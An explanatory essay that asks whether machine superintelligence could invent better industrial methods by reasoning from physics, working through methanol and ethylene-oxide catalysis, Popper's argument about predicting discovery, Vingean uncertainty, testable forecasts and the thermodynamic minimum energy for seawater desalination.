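# Can machine intelligence invent better industrial methods by reasoning from physics?

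## The claim, the objection and the three questions they contain

An industrial process is a repeatable way of turning inputs into a product at scale. Engineers judge a process by its cost, energy use, output, safety and reliability. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a capable enough machine could work out processes that no human has conceived, largely by reasoning from known physical laws. Others reply that people can't evaluate an improvement until someone can describe it, and that people find real processes by trial.

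Much of this argument has taken place within a larger debate about superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking. The usual examples in that debate are molecular machines and starships. A chemical plant is a more useful test case because engineers already agree on what would make one better.

### Methanol as a working example

Methanol is an alcohol that industry uses as a solvent, a fuel and a raw material. Plants make it from two gases, hydrogen and carbon monoxide, which combine as 2 H₂ + CO → CH₃OH. The gases hardly react on their own, so operators pass them over a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. According to NETL, the US National Energy Technology Laboratory, the usual catalyst is a mixture of copper, zinc oxide, alumina and magnesia, and conventional plants run at about 200 to 315°C and roughly 40 to 120 times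 atmospheric pressure. The reaction gives off a lot of heat, which the plant must remove.

Chemical engineers rate a reaction by its conversion, selectivity and yield. Mustansiriyah University (2025) introduces these measures in a course text, warning that showing a reaction can happen is not enough for industry. Conversion is the fraction of an input that the reaction consumes. Selectivity is the share of the consumed input that becomes the wanted product rather than by-products. Yield is the product obtained as a share of the theoretical maximum, so it falls if either conversion or selectivity falls. A reactor that consumes 25% of its carbon monoxide and turns 96% of that into methanol has a yield of 24% on a single pass.

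Plants make up for low conversion on each pass by separating out the product and returning the unreacted gas to the reactor. *Reactor Separator Recycle Networks*, a chapter on plant design, gives methanol and ammonia as its main examples of reactions that need this because they stop well short of completion. If a quarter of the carbon monoxide reacts on each pass and the plant returns 90% of what is left, the overall conversion is 0.25 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.75), or about 77%. If it returns 98%, the overall conversion rises to about 94%. Plants don't return all of it, because gases that take no part in the reaction would build up in the loop, and venting them also loses some hydrogen and carbon monoxide.

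Each of these choices affects the others. In a design study of a methanol plant, Luyben found that yield dominates the economics, because energy and equipment each cost about a tenth of the product's value. Compressing the gas takes most of the energy. Higher pressure produces more methanol but raises the power bill, while a larger reactor costs more to build and fill with catalyst but leaves less gas to recompress. Whether one catalyst is better than another therefore depends on the whole plant. A catalyst that worked at half the pressure would save a good deal of power, but it would be useless if traces of an impurity in the feed gas deactivated it within a month.

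By-products matter more in the manufacture of ethylene oxide, an ingredient of many other chemicals, which plants make by passing ethylene and oxygen over silver. Thermodynamics favours burning the ethylene to carbon dioxide and water instead. According to *An Atomically Small Addition to a Catalyst for Greener Ethylene Oxide*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, manufacturers deal with this by adding chlorine, which is toxic, diluting the feed until half of it is inert gas to prevent a runaway reaction, and passing the gases over the catalyst many times, which makes separation energy-intensive. *Potential sustainable pathway to ethylene oxide*, from STLE, a society of lubrication engineers, puts annual world production at more than $40 billion and the resulting emissions at roughly 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so raising the share of reacted ethylene that becomes ethylene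 oxide by a few percentage points would be worth a great deal.

The next stage is scale-up, the move from laboratory quantities to a working plant. A thin glass tube sheds heat through its walls almost as fast as the reaction makes it. A large vessel holds far more gas for each square metre of wall, so it may overheat under conditions that were safe on the bench. Plant gas is also less pure than the bottled gas used in the laboratory.

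The design space of methanol is the set of all possible ways of making it. Six variables, such as pressure, temperature and reactor size, with ten values each give a million designs, and a computer can go through them. But the space also contains catalysts that nobody has mixed and routes from other ingredients that nobody has considered, and no combination of those values describes them. The argument about machine invention is mostly about these untried catalysts and routes.

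### The two positions at their strongest

The broadest version of the claim covers all technology. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which a century of discovery and engineering happens in a decade. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), expects a civilisation of superhuman AI agents to develop things like molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft a year or two after it gets going. Stan Kamil Jastrzębski, a researcher cited in the news outlet RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"*, suggests that thousands of automated research cycles could lead to an "alien science" that develops differently from human science.

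The industrial version of the claim requires much less than this. People have done systematic chemistry for only a few centuries, with limited memory and patience, and have tried a tiny fraction of what physical law allows. It would be surprising if they had already found the best way to make methanol, let alone everything else. A machine that thinks faster than any research team, and has read everything the team has read, ought to find some of what people missed. This argument doesn't depend on naming a particular invention. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book on the dangers of superintelligence. They grant that a superintelligence's exact technologies are hard to predict, but think it "an easier call" that those technologies would run close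 to the physical limits.

The objection starts from the fact that the claim doesn't describe the better method. Suppose someone announces that methanol can be made at half the present cost, but can say nothing more. An engineer would ask about the yield, the compression cost, the by-products and the catalyst's lifetime. Without a description of the method, the engineer has none of these to check, and no result could prove the announcement wrong. The engineer can't estimate the odds either, because nobody can list all the possible designs. It is therefore unknown what share of them beats current practice, or whether a search would reach one of those in a year or a million years.

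The difficulty is greater if invention depends on luck. *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion*, a LessWrong post, argues that genuine novelty comes from dumb luck in human research much as it does in evolution. If that is right, faster thinking helps less than it seems to. The post also gives the usual reply, that a powerful enough intelligence could search the whole design space instead of relying on luck, but this assumes that something can search a space whose contents nobody can enumerate. A reader commenting on another LessWrong essay, *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, made the complaint more rudely, calling it a "god in the gaps" to presume that a machine with enough computing power no longer has to validate anything. The commenter cited drug discovery, where algorithms already screen the molecules but most of the chosen ones still fail, usually in tests on rats and mice.

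Both positions have weaker versions that are too easy to refute to be worth discussing. Believers in the claim can accept that a machine would still need experiments, and sceptics can accept that current methods could be improved.

### Three questions

The two sides often fail to address each other's arguments because they are answering different questions. The first is whether better methods exist. The second is whether anyone, human or machine, can find them by reasoning, and how much experiment that would take. The third is whether anyone is justified in believing in them before seeing an example.

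Ethylene oxide shows that the three questions can have different answers. *Ethylene Oxide Catalyst and Process Innovations*, a conference abstract from the industry, describes how successive catalysts raised selectivity from about 70% to 90% over three or four decades, while a handful of companies competed hard for every gain. At the start of that period, a better catalyst was already possible, whether or not anyone knew it. Finding it took those companies decades of work, but that doesn't show how little experiment might have been enough. An engineer of the time had some grounds for optimism, since about 30% of the ethylene that reacted was being burned and no physical law required that loss, but no grounds for predicting the date, price or recipe of a better catalyst.

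Advocates tend to slide from the first question to the second, arguing that because there is headroom (a gap between current practice and what physics allows), a clever machine will close it. Sceptics also make a mistake when they argue that if you cannot describe the headroom, it does not exist.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests about whether reasoning can find better methods. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even a civilisation of extremely fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but they argue that good reasoning can reduce the wait. A good reasoner may notice that old data already hold the answer, replace a slow test with a fast one, run many tests at once and untangle the combined results afterwards, or build a device that works whichever of ten guesses is true.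 They point to space probes, where trials are so expensive that engineers think very hard first. They also point to Einstein, whose general relativity waited years for the eclipse observations of 1919 but already explained a known oddity in the orbit of Mercury. The Einstein example is less relevant to catalysts than it looks, because his theory was compact and the astronomical data were clean, and neither is true for a copper and zinc surface in a stream of hot impure gas.

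*Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* makes the point more abstractly. It argues that once a reasoner knows how an environment works and what the goal is, good actions follow from those two things alone, and practice is useful only because it reveals how the environment works. Critics in the comments mainly objected that nobody has the knowledge this presupposes. One argued that no intelligence, however great, could play a particular worn pinball table expertly from a photograph, because the photograph would not show the dents and tired bumpers. A careful observer with good sensors would still need far fewer games than a human learner. The reply was that physical law is much simpler than a pinball table, and that more can be learned about it from existing data than people have so far extracted. AlphaFold, the system that predicts protein shapes, got its results from data that biologists already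 had. Both sides expect a clever machine to need fewer experiments than people do, but they disagree about how much of the answer existing records already contain.

For an industrial process, the answer probably differs from part to part. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* observes that an experienced engineer's new circuit board has a good chance of working the first time because it consists of chips whose behaviour others have measured thoroughly, and that nanomachines have no such stock of parts. In a methanol plant, the pumps, compressors and distillation columns are like the chips, and a machine intelligence might well find a better arrangement of them on paper. A new catalyst is like the nanomachine, because nobody has yet measured how it behaves.

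The question of entitlement also needs dividing, because someone can believe in an improvement "before seeing an example" with or without a description of it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel and that gunpowder could not. Epoch AI notes that the first rocket reached space 41 years later. Tsiolkovsky had no example, but he had a description, and other people could check his calculations. Someone who believes in an unspecified improvement has neither a description nor calculations to check. Epoch AI complains that futurists have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are. It proposes picking one technology, fixing some assumptions about the AI, and estimating how long the work would take. It admits that its success stories are hand-picked and that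 the record might look much worse with the failures included.

### How much experiment "first principles" leaves out

Strictly, reasoning from first principles means working from established laws and constants without fitting anything to measurements of the system being designed. In practice, people use the phrase for at least four things, each of which relies more on experiment than the one before.

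The strictest of them is pure derivation. A famous illustration is Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "That Alien Message". As *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* summarises it, a large team of physicists and cryptographers, studying a transmission from space bit by bit, could deduce something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture. The nearest equivalent in working chemistry is *ab initio* calculation. IUPAC, the international body that standardises chemical terms, defines it as quantum-mechanical calculation independent of any experiment except those that fix the fundamental constants. The same entry adds that in practice chemists need approximations to make the calculation possible. Even with unlimited computing, a reasoner could use the laws to predict how a given arrangement of atoms will behave, but not to find out which arrangement is in the reactor or what impurities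 are in the gas.

Engineers routinely calculate with measured constants. An engineer sizing a methanol reactor takes the reaction rates and heat capacities from published measurements and computes the rest. Tsiolkovsky's rocket is another example, since the energy in a fuel is a measured quantity.

Models trained on past experiments are a step further from theory, because they learn patterns from results and may contain no physics. Chemical Online's *AI Helps Chemists Design The Next Generation Of Artificial Enzymes* (2026) reports that chemists at Birmingham, Edinburgh and Oxford combined machine learning with rapid screening to find molecular cages that act as catalysts. The best cages were more than 10,000 times as active as the worst. Models that combine physical equations with AI are also common. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that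 the German company Evonik runs such models and used about 6% less steam in one distillation.

Finally, a machine can reason between experiments, where it proposes a test and uses the result to revise its reasoning. Strictly speaking, this is not first-principles work, because the system being designed supplies the data. Much of the current evidence comes from this kind of work, but a success here is only weak evidence that the same machine could have succeeded without the laboratory.

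| Kind of reasoning | What experiment supplies | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Pure derivation | Fundamental constants only | Attempts to calculate chemistry from quantum mechanics |
| Calculation with measured constants | Properties of the ingredients | Machines designed on paper before anyone could build them; the theoretical beginnings of processes such as ammonia synthesis |
| Models trained on past experiments | Many results from related systems | Computer predictions of materials and catalysts that laboratories then try to make |
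| Reasoning between experiments | Fresh results from the system itself | AI systems that direct robotic laboratories |

The rows overlap. Many predictions of new materials come from models trained on the output of approximate quantum calculations, and evidence from factories is mostly about mixtures like Evonik's. Other evidence doesn't belong to any one row. Physical limits help show whether better methods exist, the theory of computation helps show whether any searcher could find them, and conceptual argument helps show what anyone can justifiably believe beforehand.

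### What AI systems can do in December 2026

AI systems now prove new theorems in mathematics, contribute results in theoretical physics, and write and improve scientific software. They are especially strong where a computer can easily score each attempt. Google DeepMind's Empirical Research Assistance, for example, generates and scores thousands of variants of a program. Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the system produced 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the US government's combined forecast, and 40 new methods of analysing single-cell data that beat the best human-designed methods on a public leaderboard.

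Chemistry has no score that is as easy to compute. AI systems propose reactions and plan the robotic experiments that test them. But in a recent project by Google and the company Molecule.one, nearly all of the first 384 experiments contained two incompatible ingredients, according to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*. Neither the chemists nor the AI had noticed the incompatibility, and the reaction worked after they replaced one of the ingredients.

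## Whether an improvement nobody can describe can be judged in advance

The sceptics' objection, that nobody can check an improvement without a description of it, is easier to test as a numbered argument:

1. To judge that one process is better than another, someone has to compare them on cost, energy, yield, safety and reliability.
2. Before anyone has built a process, that comparison requires a description of it.
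3. An unspecified improvement comes with no description.
4. So nobody can judge in advance that an unspecified improvement is better than current practice.
5. If nobody can judge an improvement in advance, nobody has good reason to expect one.
6. So nobody has good reason to expect that a machine will find one.

The first four steps are reasonable, but step 5 confuses judging a particular process with judging whether some suitable process will turn up. The organiser of a raffle can't say which ticket will win but knows that one of them will. The organiser knows this from how raffles work, though, and nobody understands invention that well. So the objection holds only if people can never be confident of a result without examining the means.

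### Popper on tomorrow's knowledge

The best-known argument that nobody can foresee discoveries comes from Karl Popper, a philosopher of science. He used it against historicism, his name for Marxism and other theories that claim to predict history from laws of historical development. The blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the version in his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper argues that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that no rational or scientific method can predict the growth of scientific knowledge. He concludes that nobody can predict the course of history, that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicism therefore fails.

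The argument depends mostly on the claim that we cannot predict future scientific knowledge. Popper thought this claim convincing in itself, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." He accepted that this was not a proof, but said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

The claim that nobody can describe a recipe before discovering it is hard to dispute. Anyone who could write down the best methanol catalyst of 2040 today would already have discovered it. The same is true of a machine intelligence and its own future discoveries.

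Popper's argument less clearly rules out saying that a discovery is likely. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that his key claim is true only by definition, since "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now. The article compares him to a professor who warns a class that they will miss some exam questions, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article also mentions, but doesn't pursue, a more modest reply, that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a set. This reply is more useful for industrial methods because those people could say what the invention would do without knowing how it would work.

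*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates Popper's reasoning with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because population was growing and resources were finite. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food. The example is awkward for sceptics about unspecified improvements, because Malthus went wrong by leaving them out. A contemporary who said that farmers would somehow grow much more food would have been right. But the equally vague expectation that alchemists would somehow turn lead into gold was wrong.

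Several people often make the same discovery independently, which is some evidence that a discovery can be likely before anyone can describe it. Kelly (2010) counts at least three tinkerers besides Elisha Gray who had working models of the telephone years before Alexander Graham Bell got the master patent. Without Bell, the world would still have had telephones. An observer who knew how many people were trying to send speech along a wire could reasonably have bet that one of them would succeed. But this evidence is one-sided, because nobody compiles lists of things that many people independently tried and failed to invent.

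Popper allowed for limited forecasts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"). Science mostly makes conditional predictions. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because they can add to their laws a statement that the required conditions hold, and because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, properties that research lacks.

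He also warned against mistaking trends for laws, since a trend may stop when the conditions behind it change. The rise in the selectivity of ethylene oxide catalysts is a trend. If selectivity kept rising from 90% at its old pace of about half a percentage point a year, it would pass 100%, which is impossible, in a little over twenty years.

McDonough also describes Popper's contrast between clocks, which behave regularly, and clouds, which don't. Industrial invention involves both. A recipe that yields 95% ethylene oxide under given conditions will do the same next year, like a clock, but when somebody finds it depends on budgets, rivalries and luck, which are cloud-like. Popper's argument therefore rules out stating the recipe in advance and casts doubt on any predicted date for its discovery, but it doesn't rule out saying that a search of a certain size would probably succeed.

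### An air conditioner in the tenth century

A description of an improvement would not always be enough to judge it, although the objection assumes it would. Someone from the tenth or eleventh century, asked how people a thousand years later might cool a house, could sensibly suggest building it somewhere colder or running a stream through the living room. They would not think of an air conditioner, or recognise its blueprint as a way of cooling anything, because it depends on how pressure affects the temperature of a fluid and on electricity driving a compressor, and they know about neither.

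Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on a reference site about AI safety, uses this example to define strong uncontainability. The term applies when a solver can use facts the observer doesn't know, so that the observer wouldn't recognise its solution as good even when shown it. A strong chess player, by contrast, can surprise a weak one, but both know the rules, and the weak player can usually follow the explanation afterwards.

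One reason to expect machines to be strongly uncontainable is that people only partly understand some subjects. Human psychology is a common example, because people have repeatedly been surprised by the ways others found to exploit it. Another reason is that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen what their descendants would do by the twentieth, even though both belonged to the same species. It would be odd if the present generation were the first to know all the laws that matter.

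People do know some subjects well enough to rule out certain improvements in advance. Chemists have observed the rules of chemistry with great precision and know how they arise from the behaviour of molecules, so they can be confident that no mind, however clever, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. The apparent absence of aliens is weak evidence against undiscovered physics that would allow travel faster than light, because such travel would make it harder to explain why nobody has arrived. In a game as small as noughts and crosses, a superhuman player could not outplay an ordinary person, who can already play perfectly.

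Engineers can immediately reject a methanol plant that ships out more carbon than it takes in, but they need longer to judge a strange new catalyst recipe. A chemist looking at such a recipe is still much better off than the medieval observer, who lacked whole branches of physics. The chemist is missing a measurement, but can see what the recipe is for and will probably say that it might work and ought to be tried.

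People can still judge a design by a trial when strong uncontainability stops them from judging it by looking at it. Arbital's example of the medieval observer depends on nobody explaining the machine or switching it on. Once cold air came out, the observer could see that it worked without knowing any physics. Similarly, an engineer could measure the gas, power and methanol going in and out of a sealed plant without knowing what was inside, though it would take longer to find out whether the plant was safe and reliable.

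The air conditioner gives only limited support to the idea of invention by pure reasoning, because people in the twentieth century knew how gases behave from centuries of other people's experiments. The example shows that someone with more facts can produce solutions that baffle those without them, but not that thinking alone would have supplied the facts.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Chess is the standard example of being confident about a result without knowing how it will come about. A weak player can't guess a champion's moves but can be almost certain of losing. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend through a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can't predict a single turn but still expects to arrive, because the friend wants to get there and knows the way.

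Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes being unable to predict a more capable agent's actions while being fairly confident of their result. The term comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who tried to write about a superhuman mind and received a rejection letter saying that nobody could write that story. The main example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues that anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers gave up that ability when they built a program that played better than they did. As such a program improves, people become more confident that it will win but less sure of its next move.

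You can predict who will win a chess game without being able to predict the moves. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue and, before each of its turns, you write down a probability for every legal move. If there are 20 moves and you have no idea which is best, you can give each of them 5%. Then suppose you play RandomBlue, a program that picks its moves at random according to the probabilities you wrote down. Your forecast for each turn is the same for both programs, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a good chance of beating RandomBlue.

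Suppose, in a simplified game, that each of ten turns offers two plausible moves, one sound and one that loses, and you can't tell them apart. You give each move a 50% chance of being the one Deep Blue plays. Deep Blue calculates which move is sound and plays it every time. RandomBlue in effect tosses a coin each turn, so its chance of getting through all ten is one half to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. Your probabilities for single moves reflect only your own ignorance, while your belief about the result also draws on your knowledge that Deep Blue's choices depend on which moves are good.

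For the same reason, a surprising move from Deep Blue should lower your estimate of your chances, while one from RandomBlue should raise it. Deep Blue estimates its chance of winning after each possible move and picks the move with the highest estimate, so if it makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something better than the move you expected. If RandomBlue makes an unlikely move, it has probably drawn a bad one, and you can expect to win sooner.

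Readers have objected that predictable results from unpredictable steps are nothing special. One commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that nobody can predict one toss of a fair coin, but anyone can predict that about half of many tosses will be heads. Another reader mentioned the ball in a pinball machine, which takes an unpredictable path and ends up in the hole. The best reply in the comments was that someone who knows the odds at every bumper can calculate where the ball will end up, but knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to calculate who will win. That also requires knowing that he is trying to win and is good at it.

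Surprise is therefore poor evidence of ability when nothing else is known about the player. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises*, an earlier discussion of the same idea, observed that someone who moves at random is also surprising, but each surprise makes you more confident of beating them. Arbital similarly argues that an AI program may baffle people simply because it explores a part of the search space that they find hard to handle, even if it is less competent than they are overall. A bizarre catalyst recipe is worth testing if it comes from a machine with many past successes, but it is probably bad if the machine has none.

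### What a chemical plant lacks

Both players in a chess game know all the rules and can see the whole board. A reader commenting on *Vinge's Principle* noted that a person with enough paper could work through Deep Blue's calculations by hand, so the person lacks only time. With a reactor, facts may be missing too, and faster thinking helps only if those facts follow from something already known.

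Every finished chess game is a win, a loss or a draw, and the players know which within hours. A new industrial process might use less energy but produce more toxic waste and need its catalyst replaced twice as often, and engineers could reasonably disagree about whether that was an improvement. Even when they agree on what counts as an improvement, they may wait months to learn how long the catalyst lasts. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy the answers are to verify. By that rule, AI should improve more slowly at designing catalysts than at chess or programming.

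One commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* argued that predicting Kasparov's victory is no more mysterious than predicting the temperature of a room with a thermostat. Nobody can say when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room, but a working thermostat will keep the room at 20°C. People know how a thermostat does this, but they don't know how Kasparov wins, so they rely on his record of beating many strong players.

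No machine has a comparable record of inventing industrial processes, and success at mathematics is only a partial substitute, because industrial processes also have to work under physical conditions such as impure gas. Until a machine has such a record, good workmanship might be some evidence that its designs deserve attention. In an Arbital thought experiment, people find a giant alien machine and infer from its superconducting cables that capable minds built it, even though they don't know its purpose. Similarly, an engineer who saw that a baffling plant design recovered nearly all its waste heat might take the rest of the design more seriously.

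Finally, there may be little left to improve. Deep Blue could expect to win partly because its opponents made mistakes, but no machine can beat someone who plays noughts and crosses perfectly. Similarly, if current practice is already close to the best that physical law allows, a superintelligence can't improve on it by much. The room for improvement varies greatly between processes. Parts of a plant may also be simple enough for people to search exhaustively. If an ordinary computer has already checked all million combinations of pressure, temperature and reactor size, a cleverer machine won't find a better one among them.

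Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. Engineers can agree on a measure beforehand, and a machine can build a track record on smaller problems. Missing facts are harder to supply, because somebody usually has to collect them.

### Reasoning from weaker machines

Sceptics can also object that nobody can say what a superintelligence would invent, because nobody knows what one would be like. Epoch AI, in its July 2026 essay on AI futurism, suggests first considering a billion AIs that are each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, since these are easier to picture. If someone could show that these AIs would build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter ones surely could too, even though nobody knows how to model them.

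This method is appealing because people know a good deal about experts. Engineers have records of how many researchers worked on a catalyst, how long they took and how much they improved it. Economists already reason this way when they ask how fast the world economy would grow if AI merely matched human abilities, and some conclude that it could grow by more than 30% a year.

But Epoch AI's argument begins with "if you could show", and in industrial chemistry, showing it is most of the difficulty. Suppose, for illustration, that of the thirty years companies spent on a catalyst, twenty went on thinking and planning and ten on waiting for tests. A billion tireless experts might reduce the twenty years to a few weeks, but the job would still take about ten years unless they also found a way to run the tests side by side or to learn as much from fewer of them. If the proportions were reversed,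 they would save only about a third of the time. Anyone making the lower-bound argument therefore has to find out how much of the time was spent on thinking and how much on waiting for tests.

The comparison with expert-level AIs is also conclusive only if they would succeed. If they could find a better catalyst, smarter AIs with the same equipment and budget could too, but smarter AIs might still succeed where expert-level ones would probably fail. If the expert-level AIs would probably fail, Epoch AI claims only that this result would show people what they disagree about. That is still useful, because someone who thinks the experts would fail for lack of ideas has reason to expect more from a superintelligence, while someone who thinks they would fail for lack of pilot plants doesn't.

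### When "it will find something" is a forecast

Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation could refute it. "There is a better catalyst somewhere" fails this test. Finding one would prove the claim, but failed candidates can't refute it, because there are always more to try. "A superintelligence will find something" fails too, because its supporters can always say the machine wasn't intelligent enough yet. Popper accused Marxists of rescuing their theory in a similar way after its predictions failed.

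Sceptics can fairly object that "it will find something" is untestable, but this proves less than they sometimes suppose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper didn't think that untestable theories were meaningless, and he accepted that one might become testable as technology improved or as people stated it more precisely. The prediction is too safe because it rules out so little that it has few ways of being wrong. If a saving of 0.01% counts as something, almost any search will find it.

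The missing precision doesn't have to be about the method. "Kasparov will win" is compatible with a vast number of final positions, but there are also a vast number that would prove it false. The US National Academies define technology forecasting as predicting the invention, timing, characteristics, performance or spread of a useful machine, material or process. Someone can forecast the performance and the timing while leaving the characteristics blank. Such a forecast might read as follows, with numbers invented for illustration:

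> By 31 December 2031, an AI system will have designed a catalyst that makes ethylene oxide from ethylene and oxygen and turns at least 95% of the reacted ethylene into ethylene oxide. The catalyst will sustain this for 1,000 continuous hours in a pilot reactor, on plant-grade gas and at commercial plants' hourly output per litre of catalyst. Two laboratories with no stake in the result will have measured this performance. The system may use anything published before 1 January 2027 and may order up to 500 experiments. People may operate the equipment but may not choose what to test. The recipe must not appear in any earlier paper or patent. The forecast is false unless one catalyst meets all these conditions by the deadline.

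This doesn't mention a single ingredient of the catalyst, and anyone could check it. Reaching 95% would halve the loss that remains at 90% selectivity. The old trend of half a point a year would fall short, adding only two or three points in five years. The condition on output is needed because a laboratory can often get high selectivity by letting very little of the gas react. A thousand hours is about six weeks, much less than a plant operator would want, but a longer test would leave less time for the search.

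The allowance of 500 experiments matters most for the argument about reasoning. If no experiments were allowed, the forecast would test whether a machine can design a catalyst from existing knowledge alone, while success with unlimited experiments might show only that a large laboratory gets results. Without a human team given the same 500 experiments for comparison, nobody could tell whether the machine was clever or the problem was easier than people thought.

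Writing the terms down in advance stops believers from pleading afterwards that the machine needed another year, and sceptics from dismissing a successful catalyst as mere optimisation. A single failure still wouldn't refute the broader claim that machines can invent better processes. The philosopher Imre Lakatos made this point about Neptune, which astronomers found in 1846 where Newton's theory predicted it would be. He argued that if they had seen nothing there, they would have blamed the atmosphere or a cloud of asteroids before Newton's theory.

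Most honest forecasters would attach a probability to a forecast like this, so a single result can't prove them wrong, though a batch of results can come close. Someone who gives each of twenty such forecasts about different products a 30% chance should expect about six to come true. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none does is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. A sceptic who gave each a 2% chance would expect none or one to come true.

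## How much room physical law leaves for better methods

No desalination plant can make a cubic metre of fresh water from ordinary seawater with only half a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Separating that much water from its salt takes more energy by any method, including methods nobody has thought of. An engineer can calculate the minimum from what enters and leaves the plant, without knowing what happens in between. Sceptics are right that nobody can check a method without a description of it, but an engineer can still check whether physics allows the promised result.

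### Minimum work

Salt added to water spreads out by itself, but getting it back out takes work. Chemists track this with the Gibbs free energy, G = H − TS, where H is the enthalpy, or heat content, T is the absolute temperature, and S is the entropy, a measure of how thoroughly matter and energy have spread out. At constant temperature and pressure, a change that lowers G can happen by itself and could in principle deliver work. A change that raises G needs outside work at least equal to the increase in G.

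Lienhard (2018), in *Entropy Generation Minimization for Energy-Efficient Desalination*, treats a desalination plant as a black box with seawater going in and fresh water and brine coming out. If all three are at the temperature and pressure of the surroundings, the work the plant needs is

W = (G_out − G_in) + T₀ × S_gen

Here T₀ is the temperature of the surroundings and S_gen is the entropy that the plant creates through friction, heat leaks and other waste. By the second law of thermodynamics, S_gen cannot be negative, so the plant needs at least G_out − G_in. That difference depends only on the water and the brine, so it is the same for a membrane, a still or an unknown device.

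Many plants run partly on heat, which can do less work than the same amount of electricity. Engineers compare the two by their exergy, the most work that something could deliver while coming into balance with its surroundings. For heat at temperature T_H in surroundings at T₀, both in kelvin, the share that could become work is 1 − T₀/T_H, the Carnot limit. Heat at the boiling point of water, in surroundings at 25°C, has 1 − 298/373, or about a fifth, of the exergy of the same amount of electricity.

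### Fresh water from the sea

When a membrane that lets water through but not salt separates fresh water from seawater, water flows from the fresh side to the salty side. The osmotic pressure is the pressure on the salty side that just stops this flow. Higher pressure pushes water out of the seawater and leaves the salt behind. This is reverse osmosis, which most new desalination plants use.

*Tutorial review of Reverse Osmosis and Electrodialysis* (Biesheuvel, Porada and colleagues, 2021) gives the osmotic pressure of an ideal salt solution as Π = 2RTc, where R is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature and c is the salt concentration. The 2 is there because each unit of salt splits into two ions. For 525 moles of salt per cubic metre at 25°C, the pressure is 2 × 8.314 × 298 × 525, or 2.6 million pascals, about 26 times atmospheric pressure. Pushing a cubic metre of water against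 one pascal takes one joule, so desalination takes at least 2.6 million joules, or 0.72 kilowatt-hours (kWh), per cubic metre. Water Structure and Science's *Desalination* gives the same minimum, calculated from the osmotic pressure of standard seawater.

That figure is for zero recovery, where the plant takes so little fresh water that the sea gets no saltier. A real plant turns about half of its seawater into fresh water, and what remains becomes steadily harder to separate. Once a share r of the water has gone, all the salt is in the remaining 1 − r, and the osmotic pressure has risen to Π/(1 − r). Averaging this from the first drop up to a final recovery R gives

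E_min = Π × [−ln(1 − R)] / R

At 50% recovery the factor after Π is 0.693 ÷ 0.5, or 1.386, which raises the minimum to 1.00 kWh. Real seawater isn't quite an ideal solution. *The Future of Seawater Desalination* (Elimelech and Phillip, 2011) gives a minimum of 1.06 kWh for water with 35 grams of salt per litre, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Bandwidth Study on Energy Use and Potential Energy Savings Opportunities* (2017) uses the same figure.

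### What present plants use

American seawater desalination plants used an estimated 478 million kWh in 2016 to make 128 million cubic metres of water, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. That is 3.7 kWh per cubic metre, or three and a half times the minimum. The best plants use much less. Daleel's *Saudi water innovation sets new Guinness World Records* reports that the Shuaibah plant in Saudi Arabia reached 2.34 kWh per cubic metre in April 2025, including 1.7 for the separation itself.

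Part of the remaining gap comes from plant design. An ordinary plant has one pump and one line of membranes. The pump has to overcome the osmotic pressure of the brine at the far end, where the water is saltiest, so it applies more pressure than necessary everywhere else. Elimelech and Phillip calculated that such a plant would need 1.56 kWh at 50% recovery even with perfect equipment. Two stages at different pressures would need 1.28 kWh, and only an infinite number of stages would reach 1.06 kWh.

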